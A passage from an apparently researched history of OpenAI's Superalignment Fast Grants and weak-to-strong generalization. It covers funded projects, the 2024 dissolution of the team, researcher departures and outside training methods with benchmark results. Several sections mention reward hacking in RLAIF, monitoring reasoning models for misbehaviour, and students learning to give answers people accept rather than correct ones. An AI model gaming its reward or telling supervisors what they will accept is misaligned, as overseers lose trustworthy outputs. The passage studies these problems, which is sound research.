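Zhiyuan Li, an assistant professor at TTIC, and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University won a joint award in April 2024. If they heard that month, OpenAI replied a few weeks after its own deadline of 17 March. Their project was to explain why weak-to-strong generalization happens and to design better algorithms for it. Li had the kind of outside expertise the programme had hoped to attract. He worked on the theory of deep learning, including how training methods steer a network towards one of many solutions that fit the data equally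 well, which is close to the question of why a strong student doesn't simply learn its teacher's errors.

Li and Arora later joined four other researchers on the paper *Weak-to-strong generalization even in random feature networks, provably*, which *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cites. A random feature network is a simple model in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier layers keep their random starting values. The subject and the two names match the award, so the grant very likely contributed to the paper, though the match doesn't prove it. Theorists were still working on such networks in October 2026, when *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) appeared.

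In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan credited a Superalignment Fast Grant with part of their funding. (This is Hunter Lang of MIT; a different Lang worked on the 2026 tests of the confidence loss.) They came to the problem from weak supervision, an older branch of machine learning that trains models on cheap labels, some of which are wrong. In their example, two crude rules sort documents by sentiment. A document containing "incredible" gets a positive label, one containing "horrible" gets a negative label, and the rest get none.

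A student that can only weigh individual words can fit these labels perfectly by using only "incredible" and "horrible". If it does, it repeats every mistake the rules make and has no basis for labeling the remaining documents. A student that starts from a pretrained model's representation of whole sentences corrects some of the wrong labels and gives reasonable answers for documents that the rules did not cover.

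Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan's explanation depends on similar examples. When one document is wrongly labelled, many similar documents, such as paraphrases, may have correct labels. If the student tends to treat similar documents alike, copying the one wrong label would make it get many of the others wrong too, so training it to match the labels favours correcting the mistake. The researchers turned this into a mathematical bound on the student's errors and proved that the bound's main condition can, in principle, be checked on a finite amount of data. Their own check supported the condition, though they described their experiments as limited in scope.

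This account fits a result in OpenAI's appendix, where students ignored random errors but copied errors that followed an easy pattern. A random error tends to have correctly labelled neighbours, while a systematic one may have neighbours with the same wrong label. The account also shows how established fields could contribute quickly. Existing theory of weak supervision could not explain either of the student's improvements, so the researchers adapted and extended results from related subjects, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels.

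But the paper came out in May 2024, about a month after Li and Arora's award. Unless Lang and his co-authors worked exceptionally fast, most of the research was finished or well under way before any money reached them.

The timing of *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is easier to reconcile with the grant. The paper appeared in February 2025, some ten months after the awards, and credited an "OpenAI SuperAlignment Grant" and an award from the US National Science Foundation. The first is presumably the Fast Grants programme, though the name differs slightly. This project also combined theory with experiments, using the models' internal representations to predict how well a student model would perform.

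Other theorists worked on the same problem without OpenAI's money. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), published the same month as the MIT and Northwestern paper, credits two Simons Investigator Awards, which a private foundation gives to established scientists.

### Other awards

Chien-Ju Ho, an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis, received $133,000 to study what happens when the weak teachers are people. Ballard reported in *Can weak human supervision train superhuman models?* that Ho chose chess because many games by weaker players are easy to find online and because chess models of many strengths exist. Chess programs also beat every human player, which makes chess one of the few areas where people are the weaker side.

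In preliminary results, Ho found that when data is scarce, a model learns more from the games of low-skilled players than from those of experts. He compared this to a beginner, who may learn more from studying slightly better players than from studying world champions, because the beginner rarely reaches the positions champions play.

The finding differs somewhat from the effect OpenAI measured. OpenAI's weak and correct labels covered the same questions, so they differed only in accuracy. Weak and strong chess players choose different moves and also reach different positions, and the wider range of positions could account for the whole benefit. Ho's result compares two sources of training data, so it doesn't show whether the model outperformed the people it learned from. Still, the project addressed a weakness of the original experiment. Burns and colleagues had worried that future models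 would readily imitate human errors, and an experiment with a small model as the teacher can't test that. No later paper seems to credit Ho's grant, so it's hard to tell how far he got.

Yu Meng, an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, also received a Superalignment Fast Grant for one of his projects. The UVA School of Engineering and Applied Science mentioned the grant when Forbes named Meng to its 2025 30 Under 30 Asia list. Meng said his group aimed to find new training methods that would make superintelligent systems safe and beneficial. That aim could cover much of alignment research, and the university did not link the grant to a particular paper or result.

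The last of the six awards supported *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), which acknowledges the Superalignment Fast Grants and a Microsoft research programme. The paper studies a problem closely related to weak-to-strong generalization, in which people can supervise a model on easy tasks and hope it will also do well on tasks too hard for them to judge. Burns's group had started from a similar problem in 2023.

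*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* first appeared in March 2024, the month OpenAI was due to send out its decisions. The grant can therefore hardly have started the project, though it may have paid for more experiments or later revisions. OpenAI seems to have backed people who were already working on the problem, as it probably did with Lang and his co-authors. That is a sensible way to choose recipients, since they had shown they could do the work, but it doesn't bring in newcomers.

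### How much of the programme concerned weak-to-strong generalization

Three of the six known awards were for weak-to-strong generalization by name, and all three involved theory. Ho's project should also count as weak-to-strong generalization, even though its teachers are human, because the small models in OpenAI's experiment stand in for people. The paper on easy and hard tasks is closely related. Meng's project is harder to classify because his description of his group's aim would fit several of OpenAI's research directions. Apart from Meng's, none of the awards was for interpretability, honesty or adversarial robustness.

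These proportions can't be applied to the other 44 awards because the sample leans heavily toward weak-to-strong generalization. Two of the six awards came to light through papers on that subject and a third through a paper on a closely related one. A researcher with an interpretability grant would thank OpenAI in a paper on interpretability instead. The only known amount is Ho's $133,000, about 1.3% of the fund. The record supports only the claim that OpenAI funded at least three or four projects on the problem, though it may have funded many more.

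### The student fellowship

Even less is known about the students who became Superalignment Fellows. None of the recipients named above appears to have been one, and OpenAI seems not to have published how many there were. The company offered the fellowship for one year "in the first instance" and hoped to continue it if it went well, but there is no sign of a second round. The team that set up the programme no longer existed by the time the first fellows could have finished their year.

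OpenAI did not launch another fellowship for outside safety researchers until April 2026, and it used a different name, as Campus Technology reported in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). The Next Web's report, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, contrasted the launch with the end of the Superalignment team two years earlier. Given the long gap, the new fellowship looks like a separate programme rather than the second year that OpenAI had hoped to offer.

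## May to August 2024: the team is dissolved and its researchers leave

The Superalignment team began losing people while OpenAI was still choosing whom to fund. William Saunders, one of the 18 people named on the grant announcement, left in February 2024, according to Sherwood News. Grant applications closed the same month.

In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024). Both had co-written the weak-to-strong paper and were named on the grant announcement. Aschenbrenner, who seems to have done much of the organising, lost his job the same month Li and Arora won their award. Izmailov had already moved from the safety team to research on reasoning.

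The Information could not establish what either man had leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his own version in a podcast interview, which NDTV reported. He said the leak was a document he had written about the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments.

### The resignations and the end of the team

Ilya Sutskever's position had been weak since November 2023, when he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He never went back to work, according to people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. According to other reports, he was still leading the team remotely. If Kahn's sources are right, the team published its paper and opened the grants about three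 weeks after losing one of its two leaders.

Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, followed almost immediately with a post that read "I resigned", as Fortune (2024) reported. That Friday, he wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and that they had finally reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for its next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had sometimes struggled in recent months to get enough computing power for its research. Most newspapers quoted his line that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as did *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

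OpenAI dissolved the team the same day. The company said it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024). It told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that they were being reassigned. John Schulman, a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves 'Superalignment Team,' Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

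Altman first replied in a post, quoted by Quartz, agreeing with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and saying the company was committed to doing it. On Saturday, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a longer reply that safety work had to keep pace with each new model and that they would accept later release dates if a model was not yet safe enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

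Kahn read the reply as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing the models OpenAI was building. Such a shift would have hurt research on weak-to-strong generalization, which is about models that don't exist yet. But Altman and Brockman also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". A forum user reposted that passage under the title *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. Their post is too general to tell which kind of research they meant to favour.

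### The promised 20%

Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the team never came close to getting the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised in July 2023. It got a much smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Between reviews, the team could ask for extra graphics processors for new projects, but executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

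Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, because Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share of computing power. Another said the team had been short of it from the beginning, and one said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas. Grants could not easily make up for this, because academics had no access to GPT-4's weights and could not run follow-up experiments on it themselves.

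All of these sources were anonymous, and people close to a disbanded team may be bitter about it. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources also had a good reason to stay anonymous. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened former employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. (Altman said he had not known about this provision, and that OpenAI had never used it.)

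Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 is less clear, because one of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. In the second case, OpenAI could have given the team very little until mid-2026 and still kept its promise. The refusals are therefore stronger evidence that the team was a low priority than that OpenAI broke its promise.

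In July, a group of U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI to ask what it was doing to meet the commitment. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI still intended to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, NDTV reported. He added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team.

Kwon was partly right. OpenAI had written in 2023 that the computing power was for aligning superintelligence and that it expected many teams to contribute, although it called the Superalignment team its main research bet. But AI safety is much broader than aligning superintelligence, and includes work such as stopping today's chatbots from helping people write malware. If OpenAI counts that work too, it can reach 20% without using any more computing power to align superintelligence, which was the purpose of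 the promise.

### Where the paper's authors went

A commenter on the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* pointed out that four of the paper's twelve authors had left by May. By late August, seven had left. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also departed.

| Author | Named on the grant announcement | Departure from OpenAI | Later position |
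|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Yes | By August 2024 | Anthropic, then a US government post for a few days in April 2026 |
| Pavel Izmailov | Yes | Fired, April 2024 | Anthropic and New York University |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Yes | Fired, April 2024 | Founder of an AI investment fund |
| Jan Leike | Yes | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | May 2024 | Co-founder of Safe Superintelligence |
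| Jan Hendrik Kirchner | No | By August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | No | By August 2024 | Unclear |
| Bowen Baker | No | Stayed | OpenAI, at least until March 2025 |
| Leo Gao | No | Stayed | OpenAI, at least until March 2025 |
| Manas Joglekar | No | Stayed | OpenAI, at least until December 2024 |
| Yining Chen | No | None reported by August 2024 | Unclear |
| Adrien Ecoffet | No | None reported by August 2024 | Unclear |

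Anthropic, a rival AI company, gained the most from the team's breakup. Leike and several of his former colleagues continued their alignment research there, and Schulman joined them in August, less than three months after taking over alignment at OpenAI. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would thrive without him. He left Anthropic about six months later.

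Burns has since left Anthropic too. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked him to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses the security risks of new AI models, then gave the job to Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials changed their minds while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. But Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says he started work on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly uneasy about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

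The evidence about the authors who stayed comes mostly from their publications. Baker and Gao co-wrote *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025. Joglekar worked on *Deliberative Alignment*, which OpenAI published in December 2024. Chen co-wrote an OpenAI paper from July 2024, but this is weaker evidence, since papers often appear after an author has left. The same paper lists Leike, for example, who had resigned two months earlier.

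That paper was *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, on training models to write solutions that are easier to check. Members of the former team published two others at OpenAI that summer: *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, on interpretability, and *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, on scalable oversight. None of the three directly continued the weak-to-strong experiment. They probably reflect the team's work before May more than OpenAI's plans afterward.

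Safety researchers who had not worked on the paper also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April, told Goldman that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated, and described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". He also said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to let staff publish research on the risks of AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate about risk. Kokotajlo's figures are estimates, and he was a critic of the company by then, though he acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

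### Who was left to run the grants

At least seven of the 18 people OpenAI credited for the grant announcement had left the company by the end of August. Besides Saunders and the five authors in the table, Chris Clark, the head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, left at the start of May, according to Fast Company Middle East.

Burns, Izmailov, Aschenbrenner, Leike and Sutskever, who had worked on both the paper and the grants, had all left OpenAI. None of the paper's authors who remained at OpenAI was named on the grant announcement. Grant recipients could still have found someone there to answer questions about the original experiment, but no one who had set up the programme to encourage such questions.

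Two researchers named in the announcement seem to have stayed through the summer. Nat McAleese was the first author of the June paper on finding bugs. Aleksander Madry, who had led the team that tested OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities, moved to research on reasoning in July and was still publishing with the company in 2025. It is unclear whether either had anything more to do with the grants. The announcement did not list roles, so some of the less familiar names may have belonged to staff who handled contracts and payments. If those staff stayed, the programme could have kept paying its recipients without any of its original researchers.

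At least some of the money probably reached recipients. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* credited a Superalignment grant in February 2025, nine months after the team ended. The acknowledgement doesn't show when OpenAI paid, or whether it paid in instalments that the reorganisation might have delayed. If Eric Schmidt did provide half of the fund, that half may have depended less on OpenAI's internal arrangements.

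The help OpenAI had offered alongside the money was more vulnerable. For grants that began in April or May, the first quarterly progress email would have been due in July or August, after the team that requested it had been dissolved. It is unclear whether another group read the emails, ran the planned office hours or kept the shared Slack workspace going. Even if one did, newcomers had lost the chance to talk to Burns and Leike as part of the programme.

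Responsibility for long-term safety at OpenAI continued to shift afterward. The company closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor, in February 2026.

The public code is the only part of the programme that the dissolution may not have affected much. OpenAI had changed the code little since releasing it and may have stopped work on it before the team ended. Outsiders were free to repair it and keep running the experiment without the company's help.

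## 2024 to 2026: training methods from outside OpenAI

Outside researchers began publishing their own training methods within three months of OpenAI's paper, before the company had awarded any grants. The original experiment has only a few parts to vary, and between 2024 and 2026 universities and companies tried changing the loss, finding better teachers, selecting the training data, and having the teacher provide something other than an answer to each question. AI agents later searched for methods too.

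Most of the methods rely on what the student learned in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of partly pretrained language models and found that students could outperform their teachers only after enough pretraining.

### Changing the loss

OpenAI's confidence loss gives the student's own answers the same weight, α, on every question, and somebody has to choose α. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight that varies from one image to the next. They reasoned that a student should rely on its own answer when it is confident and lean on the teacher when it is not. Their weight on the student's own answer is:

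β(x) = exp(CE(f(x), f̂(x))) / [exp(CE(f(x), f̂(x))) + exp(CE(f(x), f̂w(x)))]

Here f(x) is the student's set of probabilities, f̂(x) is the student's most probable category, and f̂w(x) is the teacher's most probable category. If p is the probability the student gives to its own most probable category and q is the probability it gives to the teacher's, then β = q / (p + q).

When the two models agree, p and q are equal and β is 0.5. Suppose the student gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, and the teacher's answer is "dog". Then β is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and training pulls the student almost entirely towards "dog". So training gives less weight to the student's own answer when the student confidently disagrees with the teacher, the reverse of what Guo and colleagues intended. Either the published formula contains an error or the method works for a different reason from the one they give.

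They reported that their students outperformed models trained normally on correct labels, but those students had trained on both correct labels and the teacher's. The fairer test used only the teacher's labels. In one case, the teacher was MobileNet-V2, a small image classifier that scored 66.9% on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The student, ResNet50, scores 80.4% when trained on correct labels. With only the teacher's labels, it reached 73.3% with plain training, 74.5% with the confidence loss and 74.7% with the adaptive version.

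The adaptive loss beat the confidence loss by 0.2 to 0.4 points across five such pairs. These students had no pretraining, so their gains over the teacher must have come from something else, perhaps a larger network learning more from the same images. A test on ImageNet was closer to OpenAI's design, because the student had already trained on unlabeled images. The teacher scored 80.4%, the ceiling was 83.5%, and the three methods scored 82.3%, 82.4% and 82.5%.

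### Changing the teacher

A single small model is a crude stand-in for human supervisors, who can divide work by expertise. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) imitated this division of labour with several specialised teachers. All the teachers were AlexNet image classifiers, and the student used DINOv2, a successor to the DINO networks in OpenAI's code. One AlexNet covered all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Liu and Alahi also trained sets of two, four and eight teachers that split the categories equally, so each teacher in the largest set covered only 125.

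The method has to work out which teacher the student should follow for each photograph. The student first learns from the generalist, as in OpenAI's experiment. The method then compares the student's current guess with each specialist's answer and assigns the photograph to the specialist whose answer is closest. The student trains on the assigned labels, and the process repeats with narrower specialists. This can work even when the student's guess is only roughly right. For example, if the guess is some kind of dog, a specialist in dogs can supply the breed.

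Liu and Alahi also discard doubtful labels. They train a separate student on each specialist's labels and keep a label only if it is among that student's top three guesses. They use a similar check to compare the separate students with the main one.

Eight specialists and this filter raised the student's PGR on ImageNet by more than 15 points compared with a single teacher. The gains were 14 to 17 points on DomainNet, where each of six teachers covered one style of picture, such as sketches or paintings.

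The results depend heavily on picking the right specialist. A teacher that covers only 125 categories can classify a picture more easily than the generalist if the picture belongs to one of them, but is certain to be wrong if it doesn't. When Liu and Alahi used the correct labels to pick the specialist, each doubling of the number of teachers raised accuracy by more than five points. Their automatic method achieved about two-thirds of that improvement. They tested only images and said it was unclear whether the results would carry over to language or reward modelling.

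In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied teachers that have to label unfamiliar material, like a radiologist used to one scanner who has to read images from another. They trained a teacher on ordinary photographs and had it label damaged ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of damage, the student trained on those labels did worse than the teacher.

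Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers that differ only in their random seeds. Training starts on examples where all the teachers agree, with each teacher weighted equally. After this warm-up, RAVEN alternates between updating the student and updating the teachers' weights, so that the combined label moves towards the teachers whose answers best fit the student's own. Without the warm-up, the student could settle on whichever teacher shared its poor first guesses. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, with no information about any teacher's accuracy.

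Jeon and colleagues tested this on wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new periods. With one teacher and plain training, the student recovered an average of 2% of the gap. Averaging three teachers' labels raised this to 10%, and RAVEN with three teachers raised it to 16%. Even then, the student's average accuracy was only 51.5%, against a ceiling of 81.2%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledged that different random seeds may not reproduce the variety among human experts. Such similar teachers probably also make many of the same mistakes, and weighting cannot correct a mistake that all of them make.

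Another option is to help the teacher judge answers. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses debate, an idea from scalable oversight research. For each question and proposed answer in SciQ, one helper model argues that the answer is right and another that it is wrong. After several rounds, the weak teacher reads their final arguments, and its verdict becomes the student's training label. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, at least when the judge couldn't have answered the question alone.

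A later experiment gives some reason to think that debate helps weak judges most. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts were then more robust during training when an opponent could reply to the first debater, and more robust still when the first debater could answer back. The trained model's accuracy also improved with each added turn. With the ordinary judge, the last turn made no difference. The researchers called this tentative evidence for debate. With one reply, the weakened judge was still much less robust than the ordinary one.

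### Changing the data

Some of a weak teacher's labels are less reliable than others, so a student might do better if trained on a selection of them. The method in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) gives the teacher each question in several wordings, then drops the question or gives it less weight if the answers vary. The researchers reported improvements on four datasets. But the method only detects inconsistent answers, so it misses mistakes that the teacher repeats in every wording.

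Lang and colleagues, at Alibaba, replaced the teacher's labels with the student's own answers on questions the student could probably already answer correctly. This required a second dataset with correct answers. The student, Qwen-14B, answered the questions in that dataset, and the researchers trained it to predict which ones it had got right. On the target task, they used the student's answer as the label if its predicted chance of being right was above 80%.

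For the remaining questions, Lang and colleagues moved the teacher's label slightly towards the average label of similar questions, with a weight of 0.9 on the original and 0.1 on the average. If the teacher gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the average for similar questions was 0.9, the new label would be 0.36.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, selective training recovered 71% of the gap on SciQ, compared with 45% for plain fine-tuning. The figures were 41% and 18% on BoolQ, and 45% and 21% on CosmosQA. Selective training also came first on all three tasks when the teacher was GPT-2.

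However, the other methods in this comparison had no correct labels to learn from. The paper's "MTL" control reached 64%, 33% and 30%. MTL presumably stands for multi-task learning, meaning that the student trained on the second dataset but did not use it to choose between labels. If so, the extra training explains most of the gain on SciQ and BoolQ and about a third of it on CosmosQA. It may also explain why Lang and colleagues succeeded while EleutherAI, which had tried to use the student's own judgement without outside answers, mostly failed.

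### The classification methods on common ground

Jeon and colleagues and Lang and colleagues each tested several of these methods on the same models and data, which allows a limited comparison. The table's ImageNet and shifted-image results come from Jeon and colleagues, who used AlexNet teachers and a DINO student. The text results come from Lang and colleagues, who used the two Qwen models. All figures are PGR in per cent, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

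| Method | ImageNet | Shifted images | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61 | 2 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 68 | 3 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Guo and colleagues' adaptive loss | 66 | 2 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL loss | – | – | 50 | 34 | 31 |
| Bootstrapping | 55 | 7 | – | – | – |
| Average of three teachers | 62 | 10 | – | – | – |
| Liu and Alahi's specialised teachers | 70 | 12 | – | – | – |
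| RAVEN with five or seven teachers | 69 | 19 | – | – | – |
| Selective training | – | – | 71 | 41 | 45 |

On ImageNet, accuracy for the methods in the table ranges only from 65.7% to 68.6%. Only two methods beat OpenAI's confidence loss, which uses a single teacher, and both used seven teachers. When the images came from unfamiliar sources, changing the loss made almost no difference, while adding teachers helped somewhat. But when Jeon and colleagues used a Bayesian method to combine three teachers, running their own version of the code, the student did worse on ImageNet than a single AlexNet.

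Guo and colleagues' loss worked well on SciQ with the Qwen teacher, but did worse than plain fine-tuning on all three text tasks when the teacher was GPT-2. The reverse KL loss penalises the student mainly for favouring answers to which the teacher gives a low probability. It beat plain fine-tuning on every task with both teachers, though sometimes by only a few points of PGR.

The Jeon and Lang teams were both testing their own methods, which they had more reason to tune carefully than the rival methods. Small gaps between teacher and ceiling also exaggerate some differences. On Amazon reviews, the Jeon team's Qwen student recovered 53% of the gap with plain fine-tuning and 27% with the confidence loss, but the two students' accuracies differed by only 0.4 points.

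### From labels to written answers

These classification tasks all have a fixed list of possible answers, but supervisors of advanced AI systems will have to evaluate proofs, programs and reports.

Yang, Ma and Liu studied mathematical reasoning in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024). Their weak teacher writes out whole solutions, so a student that imitates it learns faulty steps as well as wrong answers. In their method, the student, Llama 2 70B, also writes its own solutions after seeing a few examples. It first trains only on problems where it and the teacher reach the same final answer, because that answer is more likely to be right. In a second stage, the student uses its own confidence to sort solutions into probably right and probably wrong, and preference training teaches it to favour the former. The student's mathematics improved with each of three weak teachers. The method may work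 less well when teacher and student have learned the same errors, because their agreement is then weaker evidence that an answer is right.

Later methods made more use of such contrasts. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026), first released in October 2025, compares two versions of the same weak teacher, one from before preference training and one from after it. The researchers generate text one token at a time, favouring tokens with a high score:

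score = (1 − α) · log(p_after / p_before) + α · log(p_after)

The two probabilities come from the two versions of the teacher, and α here sets how much the contrast between them counts. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.5 in both versions, while preference training has raised another from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary generation favours the first word. With α at 0.5, the scores are about −0.35 and 0.24, so the contrastive method favours the second, which better reflects the preference training. A cut-off excludes words to which the trained version gives a very low probability.

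The researchers fine-tuned the student on this text, then used a round of preference training to teach it to favour the contrastive answers over its own. They tested it on two benchmarks of open-ended requests, where a judge compares the model's answers with those of a reference model. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average score rose from 35.2 to 52.7. Fine-tuning on ordinary text from the original teacher lowered the score to 23.4, and a version with the confidence loss scored 25.3.

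After preference training, the small Qwen teacher scored 37.8, slightly more than the larger student had at the start, so the teacher was smaller but not weaker on these benchmarks. The student still finished well ahead of the teacher, so the method did more than copy the teacher's abilities. The method still needs a judge at an earlier stage, because preference training requires a ranking of answers.

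Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained a strong model on the contrast between answers from two weak models of different sizes. They built on a 2025 hypothesis by Geng and colleagues that a strong model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could have written a better one itself. Two models from the same family each answered 7,473 school mathematics problems. The researchers then used preference training to teach the student, Qwen3-8B, to favour the larger model's answers over the smaller model's.

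Although both models in every pair were worse than the student, three different pairs raised its average on four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to 73.3, 74.7 and 77.2. In a separate test on search tasks, imitating the larger weak model's answers left the student worse than before, which suggests that the gains came from comparing the two weak models.

Training on all three pairs together gave 74.9, less than training on the best pair alone. Sun and colleagues did better by training a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, for each pair and then merging the adapters. Simple averaging reached 76.5, and a method that first rotates the adapters to align their main components reached 79.3.

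The labels behind these gains were surprisingly poor. The researchers could distinguish the answers by correctness in fewer than a quarter of the pairs. In those pairs, the larger model had the right answer only about two-thirds of the time on the mathematics problems. Sun and colleagues also found a pair of search models that made the student worse, and they had no rule for predicting which pairs of models would combine well.

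The weak model can also criticise the student's answer instead of supplying its own. Someone who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution has skipped a condition. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, first tried this without any training. A strong model answered a question, a weak one criticised the answer, and the strong one revised it. With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. It improved only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

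Some of this gain probably comes from having a second try. Jin and colleagues did not test having the strong model revise without a comment, but they did test bad comments. In sixteen attempts at each IFEval request, Phi-4 succeeded at least once on 77.8% of requests without revision and 90.8% with ordinary comments. When the researchers reused comments that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, the figure was still 88.0%. The comments mattered more on GPQA Diamond, where the harmful ones eliminated the improvement.

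Jin and colleagues then used the comments for training. The student writes eight answers to each question, the critic comments on them, and the student revises its answers. The method keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment meets a standard of relevance. The student then learns to predict what it would have written with the comment, this time without seeing it.

On IFEval, Phi-4's average rose from 61.6% to 68.7%, its best score, by the end of training. On a set of 121 science questions, a smaller Qwen student rose from 38.2% to 42.7% partway through training but finished at 39.3%, a gain that could easily be noise. The filter also relies on correct answers, which a weak supervisor is supposed to lack. Without a comparison that trains on the same correct answers but no comments, it is hard to say how much the critic contributed.

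None of these studies of written answers can be added to the table of classification methods. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports win rates, which have no strong ceiling, so PGR can't be calculated from them. Sun et al. and Jin et al. measured improvement over the student's starting point, but neither reported the same student's performance with correct labels. Some of the students had also already received instruction training, while OpenAI started from models that had only been pretrained. Imitating a weaker model is more likely to harm an instruction-trained model than a pretrained one, which may be why the confidence loss looks so much worse in the contrastive study than in the others.

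### Correct labels for easy problems

In weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher usually labels every question, including those it gets wrong. A careful person might instead answer only the easy questions, and answer them correctly. Research on easy-to-hard generalization studies this case by training the student on correct labels for easy problems and testing it on hard ones.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions could often do about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, which one of the Fast Grants supported, applied the idea to judging answers, using a reward model trained on easier mathematics problems to score solutions to harder ones.

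Some researchers see this as a better model of human supervision than a small AI model that labels every question, whether or not it can answer correctly. People often know which questions they can answer reliably, and developers can choose which ones to give them. Using only correct labels also avoids a problem that worried Burns and colleagues, that future models will readily imitate human errors.

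The approach's weakness is its assumption that people can tell which problems are easy for them. In Burns and Izmailov's example, a person approves code because it looks fine, without realizing that the question was too hard. Once such labels get into the training set, the problem is weak-to-strong generalization again, and the errors are systematic, the kind that student models copy.

Correct labels on easy problems also do not specify what the student should do on hard ones. The rules "give the right answer" and "give the answer a person would accept" lead to the same behaviour wherever people judge correctly, so a student can fit every easy label while learning either rule. In existing experiments, researchers can check which rule the student has learned only because people have already solved the hard test problems.

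## 2024 to 2026: theories of when a student outperforms its teacher

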